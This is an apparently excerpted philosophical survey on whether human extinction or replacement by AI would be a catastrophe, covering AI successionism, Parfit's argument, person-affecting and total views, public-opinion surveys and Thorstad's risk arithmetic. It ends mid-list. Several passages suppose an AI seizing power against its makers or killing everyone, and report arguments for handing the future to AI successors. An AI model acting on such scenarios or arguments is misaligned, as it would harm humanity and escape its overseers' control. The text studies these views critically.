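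Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He defends it by comparison with climate change. Most people think it wrong to ruin the climate for our own profit, even though this doesn't make the people who suffer worse off, since they wouldn't have existed otherwise. The objection must therefore be that ruining the climate leads to worse lives than another policy would. Shiller sees no good way to accept this reason against making the future worse while rejecting the matching reason to make it better.

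Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and Shiller concludes that people should stop using them to sustain humans if they could support much better artificial lives more efficiently. Suppose the resources for one human life with a welfare of 50 could support ten artificial lives with a welfare of 90 each. Total welfare would be 900 instead of 50, and even someone who cares only about the average would prefer 90 to 50.

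Shiller rejects force and suicide. He imagines people having artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation being much smaller than the last. He doesn't claim that replacement is a duty, only that it would be the "good and decent thing" to do, and he would let anyone who wanted natural children have them. That freedom makes extinction unlikely, because some people will use it. Shiller also accepts that small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity.

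In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher gives another reason for wanting artificial descendants. He argues that our own lives may gain meaning from a "collective afterlife", a continuing series of human-like lives after we die, and that artificial offspring could be part of it. This argument supports creating them but doesn't imply that humans should disappear.

Shiller's conclusion has public supporters, though their arguments vary. *AI successionists* regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if people went extinct. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life was the next step in cosmic evolution. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says AI developers should aim for a "worthy successor". Sigal Samuel reported in *The people who want AI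 to replace humanity* that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a successionist gathering, though their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with the speakers.

On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. But Musk's sentence doesn't specify what should happen to humans afterwards.

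In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the label obscures a more common view in Silicon Valley, where many people reject replacement by AI but want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Homo sapiens could then die out and leave a successor, which Salon (2023) calls terminal but not final extinction. Sauchelli's distinction explains why the same person might welcome this outcome and fear an AI takeover. On the psychological approach, uploads might be the original people, while a new AI would be somebody else.

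Succession also differs from a *handover*, in which people survive under the rule of AI. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects permanent human disempowerment, which he doesn't prefer but considers much better than everyone dying. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Both men were discussing something like outcome D, in which nobody dies, and a person can oppose a handover without taking a view about successors.

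### How good would an unplanned successor be?

Shiller discusses successors that people design with care, but an AI that seized power against its makers' wishes might be quite different. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* traces the low opinion of futures shaped by such AIs to the stereotype of the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. People assume that an AI will have alien or random preferences unless someone makes extraordinary efforts to align it with human ones. The essay also quotes Paul Christiano's observation that many people have a strong intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants.

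Calling AIs "descendants" likens them to children, but companies are also human creations, and they can pursue profit long after their founders die. Few people would be glad if an automated soft drinks company filled the galaxy with bottling plants. It is not yet known whether a powerful AI would be more like a child or a company.

People can also confuse whether an AI deserves good treatment with whether it should have power. A conscious AI could be capable of terrible suffering and still want only to build more bottling plants. People should then treat it kindly, but they would have no reason to give it control of the galaxy.

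Bostrom's argument for keeping options open favours delaying any handover to machine successors, since people can hand over control later but can't take it back once they have. The argument is weaker for someone who thinks humanity is likely to destroy itself in the meantime.

### Three replies to the successionists

*The machines may feel nothing.* Shiller calls doubt about artificial minds "very reasonable", especially the doubt that we could ever know whether we had created one. Sauchelli is not convinced that the laws of nature allow digital systems to have the kind of consciousness that makes us who we are. Suppose the human future is worth 400, and a machine future would be worth 1,000 if the machines were conscious and nothing otherwise. Replacing humans with machines then has the higher expected value only if the probability that the machines are conscious is above 40 per cent. If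 humans were replaced by machines that felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Talking to the machines beforehand may not help much, because a system trained to seem sympathetic could give the same answers whether or not it felt anything.

An event can be unacceptable without being an existential catastrophe. Shiller's argument depends on a peaceful transition that does little harm to living people, so it doesn't defend an AI that kills them. Greaves explicitly judges replacement from an impartial point of view, and killing everyone alive can make almost no difference to a total of welfare. If 8 billion people lose an average of 40 years each, they lose 320 billion years of life, which is about 0.03 per cent of a machine future containing a million billion years of equally good life. Those deaths would not meet a definition of existential catastrophe that requires the loss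 of half of all expected value, but they would still be the largest crime in history.

*People may value their own kind.* Finneron-Burns tests the idea that humanity is all living humans against three imagined cases. In the first, a disaster leaves one man and one woman, who can survive but never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every life is wretched. Homo sapiens survives in all three, but she thinks that humanity has ended. This suggests that humanity consists of what people can do and enjoy, such as reason, culture and flourishing. If so, machines could have all of it even if no humans existed.

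Finneron-Burns avoids this result by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". To explain why bodies matter, she uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Whether humans or machines write symphonies may not matter from the point of view of the universe, but it matters to people. On her account, a world in which machines carry on without humans is no better than one in which humans go extinct and nothing replaces them.

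Sauchelli objects that a feeling of kinship needs a stronger justification before it can guide policy. Shiller compares attachment to our species with people's biases in favour of their own sex or race. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a racist employer rejects an applicant who exists and is worse off for it, whereas a society that declines to build artificial people rejects nobody. Once conscious machines exist, though, treating their pain as less important because they are not human would be much closer to the prejudice Shiller has in mind.

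Futurism notes that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that conscious, intelligent beings are important. If consciousness and intelligence give machines a claim to the future, they give humans one as well. Shiller can reply that he never denied this, since the humans in his proposal live out their lives in comfort, but an advocate who would accept a violent transition can't. The spread of successionism among technologists is also weak evidence for it, because ideas can spread whether or not they are true. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why the idea might catch on, not whether it is true.

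### Animals and AI systems that are not "us"

Sauchelli points out that at least some animals deserve moral recognition although they are not part of humanity, and that AI systems might too. A *moral patient* is any being whose interests matter for its own sake. A pig that can suffer is a moral patient but not a moral agent, so Ord's clause about new moral agents doesn't cover it.

Ord wrote that his focus on humanity was not meant to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or successors to Homo sapiens. In his definition, humanity is mainly the agent that can bring about good or bad futures, and anyone can benefit from the good ones. Greaves likewise counts humanity's effects on other creatures as part of the value of its future. She excludes only value that does not depend on whether humanity continues, such as the pleasures of aliens who never meet us.

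An existential catastrophe could instead be defined as the destruction of most of the potential for value *in the universe*, with no mention of humanity. Species membership would then be irrelevant, and the welfare of animals and machines would count without a special clause. But whether human extinction counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on who else exists. If humanity's future is worth 100 and alien civilisations are worth another 900, human extinction destroys only a tenth of the total and is not an existential catastrophe.

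Greaves rejects this result because she is interested in the absolute loss, not the share of some cosmic total. A similar problem could arise on Earth. If humans died out and another species evolved high intelligence 50 million years later, it would count as intelligent life that originated on Earth but would have no connection to us. Referring to "humanity and its descendants" avoids both problems. The drawback is that an existential catastrophe might then do little overall harm if an unrelated species made good use of the resources we would have used. This seems tolerable, since nobody knows whether such a species will exist or whether its influence would be good.

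Counting other moral patients changes an assessment most when humans survive. Suppose a future under human control is worth +100 to the people in it, but makes animals worse off by 30 and contains conscious machines whose suffering comes to 60. Its total value is then +10 instead of +100.

| Beneficiaries | Value of the future compared with extinction |
|---|---|
| Humans | +100 |
| Humans and animals | +70 |
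| Humans, animals and machines | +10 |

Counting only humans would make preventing extinction look ten times as valuable as it is when everyone counts. It would also miss the chance to halve the machines' suffering, which would raise the total from 10 to 40. With slightly larger figures for suffering, the total would be negative. Greaves reports that some writers already believe humanity's early extinction would be good on balance because of what people do to other species. For anyone who holds this view, extinction is a poor measure of catastrophe, and she suggests judging the size of a disaster by the value of the human lives alone.

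The figure for animals is hard to estimate even roughly, because it depends on the difference between a world with humans and a world without them. Human extinction would end factory farming, but wild animals would spread over the abandoned farmland, and many of them live short and painful lives. Concern for animals does not always favour keeping them. In a footnote, Shiller finds it about as plausible that people should end all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures with better lives.

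Conscious machines could outnumber people, because software can be copied. If there were a trillion AI systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious systems would be 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. But if the systems shared one design, probably all or none of them would be conscious, so the actual number would probably be a trillion or zero rather than 10 billion.

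Protecting people from AI systems may conflict with the systems' own welfare. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating the systems. Developers who want a safe system may confine it, alter its aims and switch it off. Doing any of these things to a person would be a serious wrong. A report that considers only effects on humans would count the gain in safety but miss the possible harm to the systems.

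### Verdicts on outcomes A and B

All humans die in both outcomes, but the machines that carry on feel nothing in A and flourish in B.

| Account | Is A an existential catastrophe? | Is B? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction of Homo sapiens | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom | Yes, if a world without experience is not desirable | No, if the machines' development is desirable |
| Ord | Yes, unless machines without experience can be moral agents | No, if the machines are moral agents and keep humanity's potential |
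| Greaves | Yes, unless the machines create other beings with good lives | No, if the machines' future is about as valuable as ours |
| Animalism | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological approach with functionalism | Yes | Not necessarily, if the machines have the right mental states |
| Finneron-Burns | Yes | Yes, and no better than A |

Outcome A is a catastrophe on every account, with exceptions only if machines can be moral or generous without feeling anything. People who care about the welfare of whoever exists disagree about B with people who care about the survival of humans. Suppose two analysts agree that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and that in 40 per cent of those cases the machines would go on to flourish as in B. Although both expect the same number of human deaths, an analyst who accepts machines as part of humanity puts the existential risk from these events at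 6 per cent, while one who follows Finneron-Burns puts it at 10 per cent.

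## Why the death of everyone might be worse than the death of nearly everyone

Outcome C, in which 99 per cent of people die and the rest recover, has nearly the same death toll as outcome A, in which nobody survives. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone ranks these in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between that war and extinction, but he thought the second difference was far greater. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* quotes his view that destroying humanity would be "much worse than most people think".

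### What Parfit's claim assumes

In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99 per cent kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit's claim that the second difference is greater therefore depends on counting some other loss, usually that of the people who would have lived later.

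Suppose that a death and a good future life that never begins each count as one loss. Let F be the number of people who would live after us in peace, and r the chance that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover fully. If they fail to recover, assume that nobody comes after them. The losses are then

99 per cent war: 7.92 billion + (1 − r) × F

Total war: 8 billion + F

The second step is greater than the first if (2r − 1) × F is more than 7.84 billion. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1983 calculation that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years. If F is that large, Parfit is right whenever recovery is even slightly more likely than not. If the survivors would probably die out, he is wrong, because the 99 per cent war would already have removed most of the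 expected future population.

If recovery is certain, Parfit's claim holds as long as a life that never begins counts for more than about one 64,000th of a death. Views that give priority to people who exist either way can therefore agree with him, and only views that give no weight to anyone else are sure to disagree. The argument also assumes that future lives would be good on balance, because preventing them would be a gain if they were mostly miserable.

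### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres asks whether it would be so bad if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, killed everyone on Earth within a week. Torres doubts this will happen, but uses the case to separate two things that people confuse. *Going Extinct* is the process of dying out, and *Being Extinct* is the state that follows, in which no people exist. This is like the difference between dying and being dead, since someone can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing.

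According to Torres, nearly everyone accepts that Going Extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short, but people disagree about whether Being Extinct is bad.

- On *equivalence views*, it adds nothing, so extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. Torres holds a qualified version and also places the philosopher Jan Narveson here.
- On *further-loss views*, the absence of people is an additional loss. Parfit and the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held views of this kind, as do many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future.
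- On *pro-extinctionist views*, a world without people would be better than one with them. David Benatar is the best-known living defender.

Torres imagines a catastrophe that gets worse with each death. After the last death, the badness stops increasing on an equivalence view, rises sharply on a further-loss view, and falls on a pro-extinctionist view.

The views differ most clearly when the way humanity goes extinct changes. Torres imagines an AI that uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. In another version, the AI kills everyone instantly and without warning.

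| View | Violent killing over a week | Instant, painless killing | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, mostly because of what follows on many versions | Very bad | Very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Very bad, though what follows is better | Wrong on most versions, though what follows is better | Good, or at least an improvement |

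An equivalence view can still treat extinction as an unusual catastrophe. People comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and Torres points out that they couldn't do so in an extinction. The last people might therefore suffer a despair that survivors of other disasters escape. This may explain why Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, lists a difference "in kind, not just degree" between catastrophes that cause extinction and others, although an equivalence view treats the difference as one of degree. But people would feel this despair only if they knew what was coming, which the victims of an instant killing would not.

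Vilaça (2026) objects in a published reply, *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, that Torres gives no clear criteria for calling these the three main positions and cites little evidence for a consensus. The first objection matters less than it might seem, since anyone comparing a world without people to one with them can judge it worse, better or neither. The second is fair, because a claim about what people agree on needs evidence.

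### The total view

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, so every good life that never begins is a loss. According to *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020), this is the most common argument among people who want to make avoiding extinction a global priority. On this view, how humanity ends matters comparatively little. Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy.

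Many people will find that verdict hard to accept. A couple who decide against having a child don't seem to have harmed anyone, and it is unclear why the same decision should become wrong when everyone makes it. A defender of the total view can reply that a choice may make the world worse without being wrong, because nobody has a duty to have children to increase total wellbeing. The couple would then have done nothing wrong, but on the total view an empty world would still be a catastrophe, even if everyone wanted it.

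### Only those who die

On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction therefore wrongs the people it kills, but not the people it prevents from ever existing. Narveson concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going, and that nothing bad would happen if everyone chose to remain childless.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. Only the last two count in contractualism, because they are complaints that actual people could make. On this view, extinction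 would not be wrong if it imposed nothing on anyone against their will.

The view that adding new people is morally neutral has a problem with bad lives. Most people who see no duty to create a happy child still think it wrong to create one whose life will be nothing but torment. But if miserable lives count against a future and happy ones count for nothing, then any future long enough to contain a miserable life is worse than extinction, and the view becomes an argument for having no new people.

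The philosopher Johann Frick has tried to justify treating the creation of happy people differently from the creation of miserable people by arguing that our reasons to promote a person's welfare are conditional on that person's existence. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick counts a possible person's misery against a world but never considers whether her happiness could count in its favour, and so assumes the asymmetry he set out to explain.

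John Broome raised a different problem, the "greediness objection", which Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses. Suppose Anna has a welfare of 50, and compare three worlds:

1. Anna lives alone with 50.
2. Anna has 50 and Ben has 40.
3. Anna has 45 and Ben has 60.

World 3 seems better than world 2, because Ben gains 20 and Anna loses only 5. If adding Ben is neutral, world 2 is not worse than world 1, so world 3 cannot be worse than world 1 either. But Anna has 5 less in world 3 than in world 1, and a neutral addition was not supposed to make up for her loss. Someone who accepts that world 3 is better than world 2 and that worlds 1 and 2 are equally good, but insists that world 3 is worse than world 1, has a circular ranking.

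The same reasoning could undermine the claim that an early end to humanity would be worse than its survival. If the absence of billions of future people is neutral in this way, it might cancel out the harm to the people who die.

### A future for other people

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Mogensen suggests in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference between these deaths and deaths in an extinction is that other people will live on afterwards, and asks why that matters. On the total view, it matters because of the number of extra lives, but other explanations don't depend on that number.

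Samuel Scheffler's answer, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), begins with people alive today. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a natural old age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity becomes infertile but nobody dies early. In either case, cancer research would lose much of its point because its benefits may be decades away. Scheffler thinks people might stop valuing much else too, and Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists music, philosophy and even the pleasures of food, drink and sex as examples.

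In passages quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us, in a specific sense, than our own. We go on caring about our work and our friends even though we know we will die, but the imminent end of humanity would do far more damage to our ability to care about anything. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on his lectures, he also thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last. If so, we would have reason to regret the end of singing and friendship even if nobody had to live through it.

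This argument supports Parfit's ranking without assuming a duty to create happy people. But part of it fails if AI kills everyone in an instant, because nobody has time to become demoralized. The rest of the argument relies on the wish for valued things to last, which doesn't obviously grow with the number of future people. A few more centuries of human life might satisfy most of that wish.

*Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) accepts that people would lose much of their motivation, but asks how they *ought* to react, since a person might despair without good reason. The philosopher Toby Handfield gives more weight to people's attachments, arguing that the main reasons to prolong our species will come from the projects and relationships of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may favour survival for a time, but he expects them eventually to favour a quicker end. The last people could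 then face a tragic choice between loyalty to one another and a duty to let humanity end.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

According to Frick, extinction would destroy humanity itself, which has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Someone who values a great painting wants to preserve it, but need not want as many paintings as possible. Similarly, Frick thinks people can have reason to sustain humanity without having reason to maximise the number of happy lives. He can therefore say that total war destroys something irreplaceable that the 99 per cent war spares, without appealing to the value of trillions of future lives, as Parfit's usual defenders do.

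The problem is that final value can conflict with welfare, and *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues that views which add such a value will inevitably face these conflicts. If every future human life would be wretched, humanity's final value would give us a reason to continue, but concern for the people who would live those lives would give us a reason to stop. Frick could say that welfare outweighs final value in such an extreme case, but he would then need some way to weigh the two in less extreme ones. The comparison with a painting doesn't help much, because a painting can survive without anyone suffering.

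### Extinction as an improvement

Benatar argues that nobody benefits from coming into existence. A life contains pleasures, which are good, and pains, which are bad. If a person never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. It follows that an empty world is better than an inhabited one, however pleasant life in it is. The argument depends on treating the two absences differently, so someone who thinks that absent pleasure is bad, or that absent pain is merely not bad, can resist it.

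Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and accepts only the second. He allows that people might have some children during a phased extinction, to make the last generation less isolated. Other pro-extinctionists appeal to the suffering that people endure in practice, or to the harm that people do to the rest of nature. Few defend killing, but Torres names one exception, the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for using engineered pathogens against humanity.

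### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then judged which difference was greater. The researchers classed those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

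They randomly assigned each of the 1,251 participants in their British sample to one of five versions of the question. The first was the plain version. The second replaced people with zebras, and in the third the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. The fourth added an instruction to consider the long term and an explanation that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. In the fifth, utopian version, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, including after recovering from the smaller catastrophe.

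The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the plain and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what percentage of the participants who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
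|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit guessed correctly about the plain version. The choice of 80 per cent, if anything, made his guess less likely to hold, since it leaves 20 per cent of humanity to die in the second step instead of 1 per cent. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims, which would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when people became sterile instead of dying. The evidence from sterility is weaker, because the difference from the plain version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

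The long-term reminder and the promise of utopia had larger effects. The utopian version includes all the factual assumptions Parfit's argument needs: recovery, a long future and good lives. Many people who seem to disagree with him about value may therefore just doubt one of these assumptions, or have never thought about them. But a quarter to a third of the public still thought the first difference was greater, as a strict person-affecting view implies.

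These results don't show that the others hold the total view. The utopian version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so they may have been moved by the losses that concern Scheffler or Frick. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that reflection favours Parfit's answer, though this correlation cannot show that reflection would change anyone's mind.

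The American and Oxford studies were replications by the same team. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later asked more simply whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143, between 66 and 70 per cent called it bad, 21 to 27 per cent said neither, and 7 to 9 per cent called it good. The minority answers don't refute Torres's consensus, since someone can regret the suffering and still think the outcome neutral or good overall, but they do show that people are far from unanimous about extinction as a whole.

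Participants thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad. This doesn't fit an equivalence view well, unless they thought that a painless death still harms the person who dies. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the dying. But Coleman and colleagues had given them a list of possible reasons, and the 2019 experiments suggest that reminding people of the future can change their answers.

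### Outcome C against outcome A

Outcome C includes a recovery, so the uncertainty about r disappears. The machines in A feel nothing and add no welfare of their own.

| Position | Comparison of A with C |
|---|---|
| Total view | A is vastly worse if the recovered future is good on balance, and may be better if it is bad |
| Strict person-affecting view | A is worse mainly because it kills about 80 million more people |
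| Scheffler | A is much worse, because nobody remains to carry on what people value |
| Frick | A is much worse, because it destroys humanity itself |
| Benatar | The killing is worse in A, but the empty world that follows is better than renewed human life |

On the strict person-affecting view, A could even be better than C. The survivors in C lose nearly everyone they know and may spend the rest of their lives in hunger and grief. If those lives were worse than no life at all, A would be less bad for everyone now alive, and the centuries of recovery would not count in C's favour.

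## How the choice of beneficiaries changes a cost-benefit calculation

Suppose a project lowers the probability of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. If only people alive today count, the project saves 80 lives in expectation, because 8 billion × 10⁻⁸ is 80. Bostrom's 2013 paper valued the same reduction at 100 million lives or more, because he also counted everyone who might live later.

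To reach this figure, Bostrom supposed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, and multiplying by a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk gives 10⁸ lives. He considered the estimate conservative because it ignores space settlement and minds that run on computers. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists larger estimates, up to the 10³⁶ future lives that Greaves and William MacAskill calculated for a humanity spread across the Milky Way.

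Thorstad also cites an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should therefore pay no more than $5,000 for each life the project is expected to save. The table shows how this limit changes with the choice of beneficiaries.

| Beneficiaries | Number | Expected lives saved | Most the donor should pay |
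|---|---|---|---|
| Americans alive today | 330 million | 3.3 | $16,500 |
| Everyone alive today | 8 billion | 80 | $400,000 |
| Future people on Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ | $500 billion |
| Future people across the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10²⁸ | $5 × 10³¹ |

### A risk that returns every century

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that every future life counts as much as a present one, but he objects to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will last the full billion years, even though it will face other dangers in later centuries.

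He develops the point in *High risk, low reward* with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 per cent, V is 4v, so the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. If people remove all of this century's risk but cannot affect later risk, they are certain to get this century, worth v, and then have the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total rises to 5v, a gain of one century's value.

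The gain is the same at any level of risk. If r is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999v, and removing this century's risk raises it to 1,000v. A high risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also means the people saved will probably not last much longer, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

A risk reduction of a fixed size is worth less when the assumed risk per century is higher. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk in every century is 20 per cent, and 0.5v if it is 2 per cent. In Bostrom's scenario, where a century contains a billion lives, a persistent risk of 20 per cent makes the 10⁻⁸ reduction worth about 50 lives instead of 100 million. That is fewer than the 80 present lives in the table because Bostrom assumed a smaller population than today's.

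Thorstad also tries assumptions that are more favourable to reducing risk. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk (from 20 to 18 per cent) is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of that distance, the cut is worth 4.5v. In the original model, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only about 0.56v. None of these gains is astronomical, though one century's value is still enormous, at a trillion years of life if 10 billion people are alive at a time.

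### Three alleged errors

Thorstad first objects in *Three mistakes* that Bostrom's "small" reduction in risk is not small. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists estimate this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, which is about 100,000 times higher. Bostrom's multiplication is valid for the *cumulative* risk over the billion years, but people today can mainly influence the risk in this century and perhaps the next few.

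The second error is to ignore *background risk*, the danger from all other threats. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its level. They assumed that humanity, if it survived, would last another million years. In their most favourable case, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to $50 if humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all sources. If the money lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises again to $250, more than the roughly $100 he takes as the benchmark for good global health programmes.

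The third is to assume that the population will be as large as the Earth or the galaxy could support. Thorstad cites Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A 10⁻⁸ chance of saving 30 billion future people and the 8 billion now alive is worth 380 lives in expectation.

Demographic projections over many centuries are uncertain, and groups with high birth rates might come to make up more of the population, though Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too. He leaves digital minds out of this part of his argument. Birth rates would hardly matter for beings that can be copied, so someone who counts conscious digital minds among the beneficiaries could accept the projection for humans and still expect an enormous future population.

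### If the danger passes

The main reply to Thorstad is that risk may not stay high. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, often attributed to Carl Sagan, new technologies make the next few centuries unusually dangerous, but humanity will be much safer if it survives them. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent under different versions of the hypothesis.

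| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

With constant risk, the same cut is worth 0.1v. The hypothesis can therefore multiply the benefit by 1,600, but only if the dangerous period is short and later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. The person should spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

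Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would lower risk so much. If the world united, for example, a government that now answers to 5 per cent of humanity would have a reason to care about twenty times as many people. This would help, but he thinks a much larger change is needed.

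Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and safety matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that danger comes from consumption in Aschenbrenner's model, while the risks that worry pessimists most come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. And countries may spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit goes to others.

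Thorstad's argument does not account for the possibility that a superintelligence aligned with human aims might itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This possibility matters a great deal for AI, but he mentions it only in a footnote and sets it aside as too complex for the paper.

Doubting the hypothesis may not be enough to refute the reply. If someone gives a 10 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table and a 90 per cent chance to constant risk, the expected value of the cut is about 16v, or 160 times its value under constant risk alone. The favourable case contributes most of the expected value unless its probability is below about 1 in 1,600. Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires near-certainty that risk will not fall in this way, or some reason to give less weight to unlikely but enormous benefits.

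### Counting only people alive today

If present lives alone justify the cost, these disputes about the distant future don't matter. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If people would each pay $70 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 of them would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. In a country of 10 million people, a programme that lowered everyone's risk by 1 in 100,000 would prevent 100 expected deaths and be worth $700 million. The government should fund it only if it costs less than that.

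Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to AI disasters, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a set of measures for the United States, including vaccine research, disease monitoring and AI safety research, and estimate the benefit as follows.

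1. The measures cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
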